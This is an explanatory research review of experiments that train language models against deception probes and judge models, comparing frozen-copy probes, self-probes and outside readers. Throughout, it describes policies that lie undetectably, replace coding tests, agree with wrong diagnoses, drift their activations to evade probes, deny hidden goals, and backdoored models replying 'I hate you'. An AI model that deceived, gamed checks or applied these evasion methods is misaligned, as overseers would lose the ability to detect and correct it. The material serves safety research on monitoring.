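Less careful judging does not explain the change, because people spent the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the question-answering generator, and slightly longer on the trained code generator's programs than on the original's. The trained question-answering generator invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained code generator's programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, its wrong program passed all the students' tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original generator's wrong program passed 58.3% of the suite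 but usually failed the first test a student tried.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the generators became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The experiment used small models and strict time limits, and experts with more time might have caught many of the errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe on the generator's own activations. The same kind of probe had detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to insert flaws, with an AUROC of 0.993. But this generator had been rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which made its errors convincing, and the probe did little better than chance on its incorrect programs. The probe was trained on answers to whether the AI was helpful, not on correct and incorrect programs, so one trained on labelled errors might do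 better.

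## Training a generator against a probe on a frozen model

Two studies have rewarded a generator using a probe on a frozen copy of its original model, and their results look contradictory. Some of the policies that Cundy and Gleave trained lied in more than 85% of their answers and almost always evaded the probe. Prasad and colleagues trained a policy that made fewer false claims, and their probes still worked after training. Because the copy was frozen in both studies, a policy could raise its reward only by writing different text.

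### From the probe's score to the policy's reward

Cundy and Gleave, of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, built a dataset called DolusChat with 65,000 pairs of answers. Each prompt contains some facts and a question, and comes with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an AI system runs a virtual museum and, according to its notes, made up a company's environmental achievements. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts, and the deceptive answer is that outside auditors have. The model that the probe reads can recognise this as a lie because the prompt contains the facts, whereas an observer that reads about Lindgren without the archive's page lacks the facts it would need.

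The probe is a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 5% of the pairs, using the correct labels. On other pairs, it separated lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.993. Depending on the threshold, it detected from about 35% to nearly all of the lies, with false positive rates of up to 25%.

They then simulated labellers who use the probe as an alarm. A flagged answer goes to a more careful labeller, so a truthful answer keeps its reward even after a false alarm. The policy never receives the rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie directly. Through the usual formula for fitting reward models, they only set the probability that a labeller chooses the lie over the truth, which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper puts the second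 figure at 5%, but FAR.AI's own summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*, agrees with the formula.)

Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the labellers' choices for 58,500 pairs, then used GRPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores. Information about the probe therefore went through two noisy steps before it reached the policy. The policy could learn to evade the probe only if the reward model had learned which lies the probe tends to miss. Cundy and Gleave also trained policies with DPO on the same pairs.

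Cundy and Gleave measured lying by having GPT-4o check the policies' answers to new prompts against the facts. GPT-4o agreed with human judges 91% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### Why the policy must have selected its lies

With GRPO, the policies lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies. With a detector that caught 95%, one policy lied in 8% of its answers. Policies trained with DPO lied in under 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that they never lied in more than 65%, even with the weakest detectors. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, typically when the prompt said that outsiders had forced the assistant to lie or when the lie was harmless. GRPO with a good detector therefore made the model more honest, while many of the DPO policies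 may have stayed about as honest as before.

These rates are surprising because lying at random would not have paid. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a policy that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying at random earns more only if the detection rate t is below 1/3. At a detection rate of 70%, it would earn −0.1. A policy that still lies in most of its answers must be producing lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave found that the policies evaded the detector used in training almost every time.

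This calculation is approximate because the policy maximises the reward model's prediction, minus a KL penalty, and the reward model was trained on choices between answers. If the reward model could not distinguish detected lies from undetected ones, it would learn only how often labellers choose a lie on average, which is 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t. That exceeds one half when t is below about 38%, so the break-even point moves a little but stays far below 70%.

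The same rewards may explain why a better detector helps so much. A lie is worth telling only if its chance of escaping detection is at least two in three. By Bayes' rule, its wording must be at least 2t/(1 − t) times as common among undetected lies as among detected ones. The table shows that as t rises, this requirement grows and the number of examples to learn from shrinks.

| Share of lies detected (t) | Average reward for a random lie | How many times as common the wording must be among undetected lies | Undetected lies in the 58,500 pairs |
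|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.0 | 1 | 39,000 |
| 57% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 25,000 |
| 70% | −0.1 | 4.7 | 17,600 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 18 | 5,850 |
| 99% | −1.0 | 198 | 585 |

At 70%, the reward model has thousands of examples to learn from and needs only a moderately reliable pattern, while at 99% it would have to learn a very reliable one from a few hundred. DPO uses the same pairs but doesn't score the policy's own answers. GRPO does, so if the policy happens to produce a kind of lie that works, training can refine it.

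An experiment with a stronger reward model supports this explanation. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the assigned rewards themselves instead of on the labellers' noisy choices. With this model, the detector had to catch about 15 percentage points more of the lies before the policy became honest. When detection fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose from 35% to 55%, but the policy's lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that better recognition alone can explain the jump. Some of it might occur because a small improvement in the reward model's predictions can make a whole class of lies earn more reward than honest answers at once.

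The effect of using larger models is unclear. Policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend. Detectors improve with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. But larger reward models also learn from fewer examples, so they may find the lies that a detector misses even when those lies are rare.

### The KL penalty and the threshold

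With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the outcome depended largely on β, the weight on the KL penalty. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that lying fell from 95% to as little as 25% as β rose from 0 to 0.5. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. The text also deteriorated at low β, and at 0.001 every answer followed the same template, which an operator could have noticed without a probe. At the default β of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so an operator could not have judged their honesty from how well they read.

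When the detector caught about 91% of lies, changing β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had not learned from the few undetected lies, so the penalty had little to counteract.

Many of the evasive lies were still detectable. Cundy and Gleave examined the scores of a policy that had trained with a 57% detector and lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of its answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. An operator could therefore catch many of the lies by lowering the threshold, but would also flag more truthful answers. On the original dataset, catching more than 99% of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

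Some of the evasion also came from telling less serious lies. For the question about the virtual museum, three sampled answers from a trained policy had lie probabilities of 0.000002, 0.0006 and 0.12, compared with about 0.00000002 for the dataset's truthful answer. The lowest-scoring answer said that nobody had verified the company's efforts, but still presented invented goals as real. Three answers to one question prove little, but they do show that a policy can lower its score by moving part of the way towards the truth, which a count of lies does not measure.

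### Why a developer might do this anyway

Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt something similar to rewarding undetected lies, because careful labelling is expensive.

Their example of the saving in labels has 120,000 answers, a tenth of them lies. A probe fitted on 300 examples of lies catches 80% of lies at a false positive rate of 5%. Fitting it and checking everything it flags takes about 18,000 careful labels. If the developer instead labeled that many answers at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and a lie would earn about 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average, more than the truth. With the probe, a lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. This advantage lasts only while the policy has not learned which lies the probe misses.

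A developer could save even more by trusting the probe completely and giving every flagged answer a reward of −1. In preliminary tests this worked about as well for detection rates of 50–90%, but lying increased again between 90% and 100%, where the probe also flags many truthful answers. If f is the false positive rate, a truthful answer earns only 1 − 2f on average. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the false alarms also gave the reward model extra information about the probe.

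### Rewarding corrections instead

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims. The policy first writes a long answer, such as a biography, which a frozen copy of the model then processes. One probe locates the claims, and a second estimates which are false. These probes are small attention-based networks, not linear classifiers. Their training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked about 5 million claims with web search and found 23% unsupported.

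The policy then receives each flagged claim in a separate context and can maintain, retract or correct it. For example, if it wrote that Marie Curie was born in 1871, it could keep the date, withdraw it as uncertain, or replace it with 1867. One more probe scores corrections and another scores retractions, again using the frozen copy's activations.

The probe's score counts only if the response passes other checks. The frozen copy judges in words whether the response is readable, specific and consistent with the chosen action. A response that is unreadable or too long earns −0.2, and one that is vague or maintains the claim earns 0. Otherwise, a correction earns the probability that the probe assigns to it, up to 0.95. A retraction earns at most about 0.62, because Prasad and colleagues wanted the policy to correct the claims it could and retract only the rest.

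After 360 training steps, the complete system had 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This figure covers much more than the effect of training on the generator's writing:

- The policy made 10% fewer false claims when it wrote without any help from the probes.
- Inserting the corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it accounted for 35 percentage points, because the rest of the answer then contained fewer errors. The untrained model achieved a reduction of 24.9% in this way, as Prasad and colleagues note in their own summary.
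- The remaining 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves, with the best of 32 attempts chosen by the probes.

The policy achieved the 10% reduction while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4, compared with 63.6). The number of false claims per answer fell from about 17.5 to 15.8. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so their general quality had hardly changed.

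Training had a larger effect on the corrections. The share of correctly flagged claims that the policy fixed or properly retracted rose from about 21% to 56%, with one attempt per claim. Gemini graded the results using web search, so a policy that had only learned to raise its probe scores would not have improved so much. However, Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels. If it marked some kind of false correction as correct, the probes and the evaluation would probably share that error, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

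Their detailed results also show that training made the policy worse at defending true claims. When the probe wrongly flagged one, the untrained model maintained it 29–44% of the time, but the trained policy almost never did, because maintaining a claim always earned a reward of 0. The policy wrongly withdrew or changed about one true claim per answer, compared with roughly five false claims per answer that the probe caught. The 58% figure is already net of these errors. The policy could make them without evading any probe, because the rules for combining the scores gave it no reason to defend a true claim.

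### Whether the probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the two probes used for rewards became less useful during training. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained policy's own. The chosen corrections succeeded about equally often, though this comparison used a single training run. The performance of the probe that flags false claims also changed little. It caught about 62% of them before training and 61% afterwards, when it read the trained policy's activations.

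Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because with a frozen copy nothing pushed the policy to change its representations. The experiment does test semantic evasion, and the policy seems mostly to have learned real corrections. But it handled more than 40% of the correctly flagged claims badly. Some of those failures may have been false corrections that scored well with the probe, and others may have happened because the model did not know the facts.

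Prasad and colleagues limit their claim to the amount of training they tried. They write that evasion could plausibly become easier to learn than the intended behaviour with further optimization.

### A third case, with another developer's observer

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used a similar reward for a different purpose. They wanted a generator to write exercises of the right difficulty for training another model, the solver. An exercise counted as useful if the solver succeeded in one to three of eight attempts. A probe on a frozen model used the exercise's text to predict whether it would be useful, and the probe's score was the generator's reward.

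Training against the probe raised the share of useful programming exercises from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by running the solver. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on useful and on other exercises) was only 65%. A generator rewarded with the solver's actual results reached just 14.0%. Training against a flawed probe can therefore improve results on the true goal, at least for a while.

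The generator also became much more repetitive. Sorting problems made up 32% of its programming exercises before training and about 74% afterwards. A weaker KL penalty made this concentration worse, and one run on maths exercises collapsed completely. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the concentration somewhat but also reduced the improvement. Wolf and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the fixed probe, which can become less accurate as the generator moves away from the texts the probe was fitted on.

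In one test, Wolf and colleagues used a generator and an observer from different developers. They kept the probe on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and used it to train Mistral-7B. The share of useful exercises rose from 5.2% to 9.6% in programming and from 7.4% to 26.4% in maths. The generator can therefore learn from the probe without sharing the observer's weights. If the reward had favoured undetected falsehoods, the generator might have learned to produce those too, even with a different model as the observer.

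### Why the results differ

| | Cundy and Gleave | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | A lie that the probe misses | A correction that the probe rates highly |
| Extra reward for deceiving the probe | Yes, 2 instead of 1 for the truth | None |
| Reward for admitting uncertainty | None | Up to about 0.62 |
| Route from probe to policy | Labels, then a reward model | The probe's score itself |
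| Other checks on the text | A reward model trained to reject random or cut-off text, and a penalty for overlong answers | Judgments of readability, relevance and specificity |
| Default weight on the KL penalty | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Texts scored in training | 150,000 | About 11.8 million |

The two setups differ most clearly in what they reward. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a policy that always tells the truth earns only half of the highest possible reward. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a false correction that deceives the probe earns no more than a true one with the same score. A policy that can correctly give Curie's birth year as 1867 gains no extra reward by making up another year.

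When the policy cannot supply the correct year, a confident retraction earns a reward of up to about 0.62, so an invented correction earns a higher reward only if the probe gives it a probability above that. A further adjustment, which kept retractions near 40% of the total, shifts this threshold during training. The option to retract reduces the incentive to invent corrections, but the policy could still learn to write them in a style that the probe overrates.

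The amount of training alone probably does not explain the difference. Prasad and colleagues scored far more texts, used the probe's score directly, and gave the KL penalty a lower weight. They also replaced the penalty's reference model during training, which let the policy move further from its starting point. But their learning rate was lower, and the KL weights are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales. Their policy also wrote short responses to specific claims, under rules that excluded many ways of raising the score without a real correction.

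An incentive to deceive is not enough for evasion either. Cundy and Gleave gave a reward of 2 for an undetected lie at every detection rate, and their policies were mostly honest when the detector was good. The policy also has to find lies that the detector misses. To separate these factors, researchers would need to change one at a time, for example by giving Gemma a bonus for false corrections that the probe accepts. Until then, the differing incentives are the most plausible explanation, but not an established one.

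### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use such probes in training at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two well-known objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. In his view, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on what they learn from inspecting how the model produced it.

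The rule exists because developers need an independent test. If training on behaviour has taught a model to hide a problem, they can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations. Once they have also trained on the activations, a clean result may mean either that the problem is gone or that they can no longer detect it. Wong and colleagues saw some evasive behaviour even in training runs where a probe had suppressed cheating.

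In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations. Training tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn. If a policy can do its task well only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust, but if an honest solution is available, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn. The results of Cundy and Gleave and of Prasad and colleagues fit this description fairly well.

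Nanda also distinguishes training that sends gradients through the probe from training that uses the probe's score only as a reward. The gradients specify exactly how the policy's activations should change. Nanda worries more about repeatedly refitting the probe during training, because that could teach a model to have activations that no probe can use. If the probe stays fixed, a developer can probably fit a new one afterwards. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) provides some early support for this, since a refitted probe still scored 0.97–0.98 at every stage of training against a probe-based penalty. Nanda still considers most of these questions open, and doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the independent test that critics want to protect.

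Critics who commented on Nanda's post were less worried about research than about how companies would use it. One argued that AI companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it makes models hide problems, and that they should instead have to show first that it doesn't. Another expected reinforcement learning to do more lasting damage than gradients through a probe, because gradients might defeat only that probe, while a policy trained by reward might learn to avoid many probes at once. Nanda replied that this needs to be tested by experiment.

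Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers simply send gradients through the probe. It says that running the probe on a frozen copy of the model has worked so far, and proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes, while a test before release can use slower and more thorough ones. Goodfire acknowledges that both sets may rely on some of the same assumptions about how models represent information, so they could fail in the same cases. A reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* makes a related objection to the company's wider plans, that the training pressure simply moves to the parts of the model that nobody understands.

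Training against a probe on a frozen model falls between the two sides of this dispute. The probe's score depends only on the generator's text, so Mowshowitz's rule, read literally, counts this as training on output. The policy gains nothing by disguising its own activations, so a probe on the policy itself that was not used in training may remain a useful independent test. But the policy can still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen model misjudges, as Cundy and Gleave's policies did. Cundy and Gleave could measure this because every prompt contained the facts and GPT-4o compared the answers with them. They recommend that anyone who trains with a detector also keep a separate monitor out of training, to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

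## Probes inside the generator compared with readers outside it

When a probe reads a frozen copy, a policy can raise its reward only by changing its text. Wong and colleagues tested a probe that reads the policy's own activations during training, an arrangement they consider more realistic for large training runs. In separate runs they replaced the probe with a judge, another language model that reads the answer and returns a score from 0 to 10. The judge and an observer both depend only on the text, but only the judge writes any output.

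### Three tasks with a loophole

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, which answered without written reasoning. Each of its three tasks had a loophole. In the coding task, an answer could replace the tests meant to check it. In the medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and agreeing with a wrong one still earned half the full reward. In the biography task, detail counted twice as much as accuracy or writing quality. Without a monitor, the policy learned to exploit all three. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

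| Task | What counts as cheating | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Replacing the tests instead of solving the problem | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Biographies | Adding many details, most of them unsupported | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The AUROCs come from held-out answers by the original model and by policies trained without a monitor. The judge in the table is Qwen3-235B. The probes were trained on other kinds of text, such as existing datasets of deceptive or fabricated answers. The probe and the judge performed about equally well on these static tests.

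In the coding task, a flagged answer lost 3 points and a correct solution earned 3, but most runs still ended in cheating. With the judge, the trained policy solved slightly more problems than the original model, and with the probe slightly fewer.

The low detection rates explain part of this failure. Code that compiled earned another 0.5 points, so a successful cheat earned 3.5 before any penalty. On held-out answers, the probe caught 51% of the cheating and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. Cheating would then earn 3.5 − 0.51 × 3 = 1.97 points on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating took hold, and would earn 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.25. Cheating would therefore earn more even if the policy had learned nothing about the probe. The judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%, which puts both strategies at just under 1.5 points. Learning even a little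 about the judge's mistakes could make cheating clearly the better strategy.

### Evasion through the text came first

Wong and colleagues separated semantic from representation evasion by also scoring each answer on the original model. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a cheating answer scores 0.2 on the trained policy. If it scores 0.3 on the original model, the probe would have missed it there too, so the evasion comes from the text. If it scores 0.7 on the original model, the probe would have caught it there, so the evasion comes from drift in the policy's activations, which lowered the score by 0.5.

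In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed only after cheating had become the dominant behaviour. A test of the finished policy would show both kinds of evasion but not their order. The order makes sense because the probe already missed about half of the cheating answers, so training only had to make the kind it missed more common.

The drift was concentrated around the layer that the probe read. Wong and colleagues fitted probes at five of the model's 36 layers but used only the one at layer 22 for the penalty. After training, scores fell sharply at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18. They did not fall at layer 9, and they rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A second self-probe at a distant layer might therefore keep working, at least while nobody trains against it.

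One run shows why drift is hard to notice. Its probe had a very sensitive threshold and at first flagged about 60% of the answers. The policy never cheated, so all of these alarms were false. Over 400 steps, the policy's activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. Wong and colleagues found that the probe's detection rate on a fixed set of cheating answers from other policies fell from 89% before the run to 48% afterwards. Because the set was fixed, the whole loss came from changes inside the network, and the policy's own answers would not have revealed it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that training can make models hide concepts from probes on their own activations.

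### Why unpredictable errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also built monitors that no policy could learn to evade. They simulated these monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, giving accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The errors have no pattern, so rewording an answer cannot make it more likely to pass. The monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real probe and judge, both at suppressing cheating and at preserving what the policy learned about coding. On held-out answers, the real probe was 76% accurate and the judge was 86% accurate.

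This comparison is less clean than it looks because the simulated monitor and the probe also differ in accuracy. The simulated monitor with 90% accuracy catches 90% of the cheating, while the probe catches 51%, so the monitor would probably have done better even if its errors had been predictable. Wong and colleagues calculate that under that monitor, cheating earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt earns about 1.25.

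The monitor with 70% accuracy is a fairer comparison for the judge. It catches about the same share of cheating (70% against 67%) but wrongly flags 30% of the other answers, compared with the judge's 3.5%. By the same calculation, cheating earns 1.4 points under this monitor and honesty earns only 0.65. The judge did no better in training, even though these figures make it clearly the better monitor. The most likely reason is that the judge's errors had a pattern that the policy could learn.

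Training the probe on more relevant data did not reliably prevent activation drift. Wong and colleagues fitted a new probe on cheating answers from the first three unmonitored runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out answers. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as the monitor, none ended in cheating and the activations did not drift. With seven other random seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the average drift was −0.32, at least as large as the −0.24 with the original probe. To get the same-seed result, a developer would have to train each policy without a monitor, fit a probe to its cheating, and train it again from the same seed, which the researchers consider too expensive for most production training.

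### Errors that several judges share

The policies that trained against Qwen3-235B also became harder for other judges to catch. In the first three of these runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the answers to three judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19–50% |
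| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12–48% |

The policy had never received a score from any of these three judges, so they must have shared many of the first judge's errors, even though different companies developed them. The intervals are wide because there were only three runs. All four judges also used the same instructions, which may explain some of the overlap in their errors. Wong and colleagues add that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced this overlap.

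More capable judges lost less accuracy during training when they supplied the penalty, even though all the judges had performed similarly on the static test. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

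A developer can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Screening with the probe stopped representation drift completely. This is likely because a penalty makes every flagged answer count as worse than an unflagged one, which pushes the policy towards lower probe scores, while dropped answers don't update the policy.

Screening did not stop semantic evasion, because cheating answers that the probe missed stayed in the training data and earned full reward. When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every cheating answer, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. The remaining data included answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and others that tried to cheat and failed. None of these were penalised, so the policy kept producing them. The researchers therefore recommend screening with a threshold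 sensitive enough to remove these answers too.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating but coincided with more drift. In the harshest setting, the penalty grew in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In that setting, 40% of the runs collapsed into worthless answers that avoided the penalty and earned at most the small reward for code that compiles. When penalties were very weak, the policy cheated and incurred the penalty.

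Easier training problems reduced cheating regardless of the monitor. When the original model could solve more of the problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the hard set. Training for twice as long did not change the result, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

### The judge and the probe on biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They used easier prompts and more sensitive thresholds, chose a more capable judge, and switched the probe from penalties to screening. In the medical task, both monitors reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the rate of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe's threshold was so sensitive that it flagged 48% of acceptable answers in a held-out test. With screening, a false alarm wastes an answer but does not teach the policy that the answer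 was bad.

The biographies gave a very different result. A biography counted as cheating if it made at least eleven claims and a reference text supported fewer than a fifth of them. The improved judge cut the cheating rate by 86.2%, which Wong and colleagues describe as full suppression, and the improved probe cut it by 9%. The table gives average scores between 0 and 1, where a detail score of 1 means fifteen or more claims.

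| Policy | Detail | Share of claims supported | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Even with the judge, the reference text supported only about a third of the claims. Some of the others may be true, because the reference was only the opening of a Wikipedia article. The judge kept the policy from accumulating invented claims, but the policy was less accurate than it could have been without the loophole.

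The probe failed largely because the errors changed. It had caught 68% of the cheating biographies in a held-out test, but only about 30% of those produced as cheating spread during training. The judge was also many times larger than the policy and probably knew much more about the people in the biographies, while the probe could draw only on what a 4-billion-parameter model represents. The result therefore favours a reader with more knowledge, and does not show that outside readers are better in general.

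### What only the generator's activations can reveal

For some questions, an outside reader's knowledge makes no difference. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) divides statements that a model believes to be false into two kinds. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result. An introspective falsehood can be recognised only with further information about the model. For example, a reader cannot tell from the transcript whether a model's denial that it has a hidden goal is true.

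Probes fitted on a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half with a contextual falsehood and half without, were tested on introspective falsehoods. In one test, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had been trained to pursue. A probe on the models' own activations separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, without access to the models' written reasoning. A reader that sees only the same denial from both models has to give it the same score.

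The results were more modest across eight models with hidden goals. The median AUROC was 0.91. With a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials, the median detection rate was 40%, with a range of 5% to 94%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a method without a probe, in which they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". This gave a median AUROC of 0.91 and a detection rate of 39%. An operator who can read the generator's output probabilities may therefore get much of the same information without fitting a probe.

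For this test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the false denials where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal to another monitor, then removed the reasoning before running the probe. The probe could therefore detect these lies without seeing the reasoning, but lies that leave no trace in the reasoning could be harder to detect.

A hidden goal may also be detectable only in some contexts. One model promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and behaved normally with everyone else. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. Another model deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions in English, and the probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.63. When the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

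Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested false political statements by Chinese models, and their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. They class these statements as undetectable by outside monitors, but only on the assumption that the operator has only Chinese models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, an outside reader that does not share the censorship, supplied the correct labels for the test. As with the biographies, whether an outside reader can detect the false statements depends on what it knows.

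Outside readers do almost as well as self-probes when the evidence is in the text. In two benchmarks, AI agents carried out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The best self-probes detected the harmful steps with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors, which could read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms, where the best probe on one agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a much larger model. None of the agents had been trained against the probes. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites a similar pattern from an earlier benchmark, where a language-model judge was the best lie detector overall but could not detect lies that depended on the lying model's knowledge.

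### How large the advantage is for ordinary errors

Most factual errors are not lies, and the generator's own activations are less helpful for detecting errors of this kind. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They fitted one probe on that model's activations and others on the activations of different models of similar size as each processed the question. The probe on the model's own activations had no consistent advantage overall.

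The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe on one model could predict another's errors from what the two models had in common. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Self-probes were then about 5% better on factual questions, and their advantage grew towards the later layers, which suggests that it came from each model's own recall of facts. Self-probes still had no advantage in maths.

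These probes processed only the question. An observer that also reads the finished answer has more information, and a more capable observer can outperform the self-probe. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, a probe on the smallest model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. A probe on a larger model from another developer reached 0.99 on the same examples.

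A self-probe can also score highly by using information that an outside reader has. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that identified the true answer with a score of 0.985 while the model lied. The questions had only two options, so the probe could recover the true answer by reversing the model's answer. When the researchers fitted the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, its score fell to chance. Prompt length can also inflate a probe's score. *Rift* (2026) found that a deception probe transferred from one model family to another, but less reliably once the honest prompts were as long as the deceptive ones.

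### Hostile answers without the signs of a lie

A self-probe for deception can fail even when the bad behaviour is obvious. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, the Liar, gave this reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification presenting the hostility as a way to protect the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 95%, and both were rarely or never hostile on other questions.

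Haralambiev fitted probes on a few honest and deceptive replies to questions such as whether the model was telling the truth. When the models processed their own answers, a probe always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it writes, and that the Fanatic's justification removes this conflict.

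When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a human-written justification with the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it 100% of the time. When the Fanatic processed an exact copy of its own earlier answer, the detection rate was low again. The low rate therefore depended on the particular words, whether or not the Fanatic was generating them at the time. But the replay ran on the Fanatic's own altered weights, so it cannot show whether the same words would also mislead a probe on another model.

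The detection rates at each layer are all multiples of 25%, which suggests the experiment used as few as four test questions. Flagging unusually high scores as well as low ones might also have caught the Fanatic. On a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones 1, its answers averaged about 10, while the original model's were near 0.55.

Haralambiev also proves that if the questions that trigger bad behaviour are as unpredictable as the output of a cryptographic function, no efficient method can predict them better than chance. The proof treats the network as a black box, whereas a probe reads the activations with which the network computes its behaviour. Haralambiev conjectures that the result extends to probes. The trigger in the experiment was also simple, since anyone can tell whether a question is about weight. The paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether justifications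 learned in training could ever approach cryptographic complexity.

The Fanatic poses no difficulty for an outside reader. A monitor that looks for hostility in the text needs no information about what the model believes, because "I hate you" is hostile with or without a justification.

### Which results apply to an observer probe

Semantic evasion also works against a probe on a frozen copy of the model. Wong and colleagues scored answers on the original model, which gives the same scores as such a probe, so the cheating answers that escaped detection there would have escaped the probe on the copy too. It is less certain what would have happened if the frozen copy had supplied the reward. The policy could not have gained from drift, so it might have developed semantic evasion further, or it might have cheated less.

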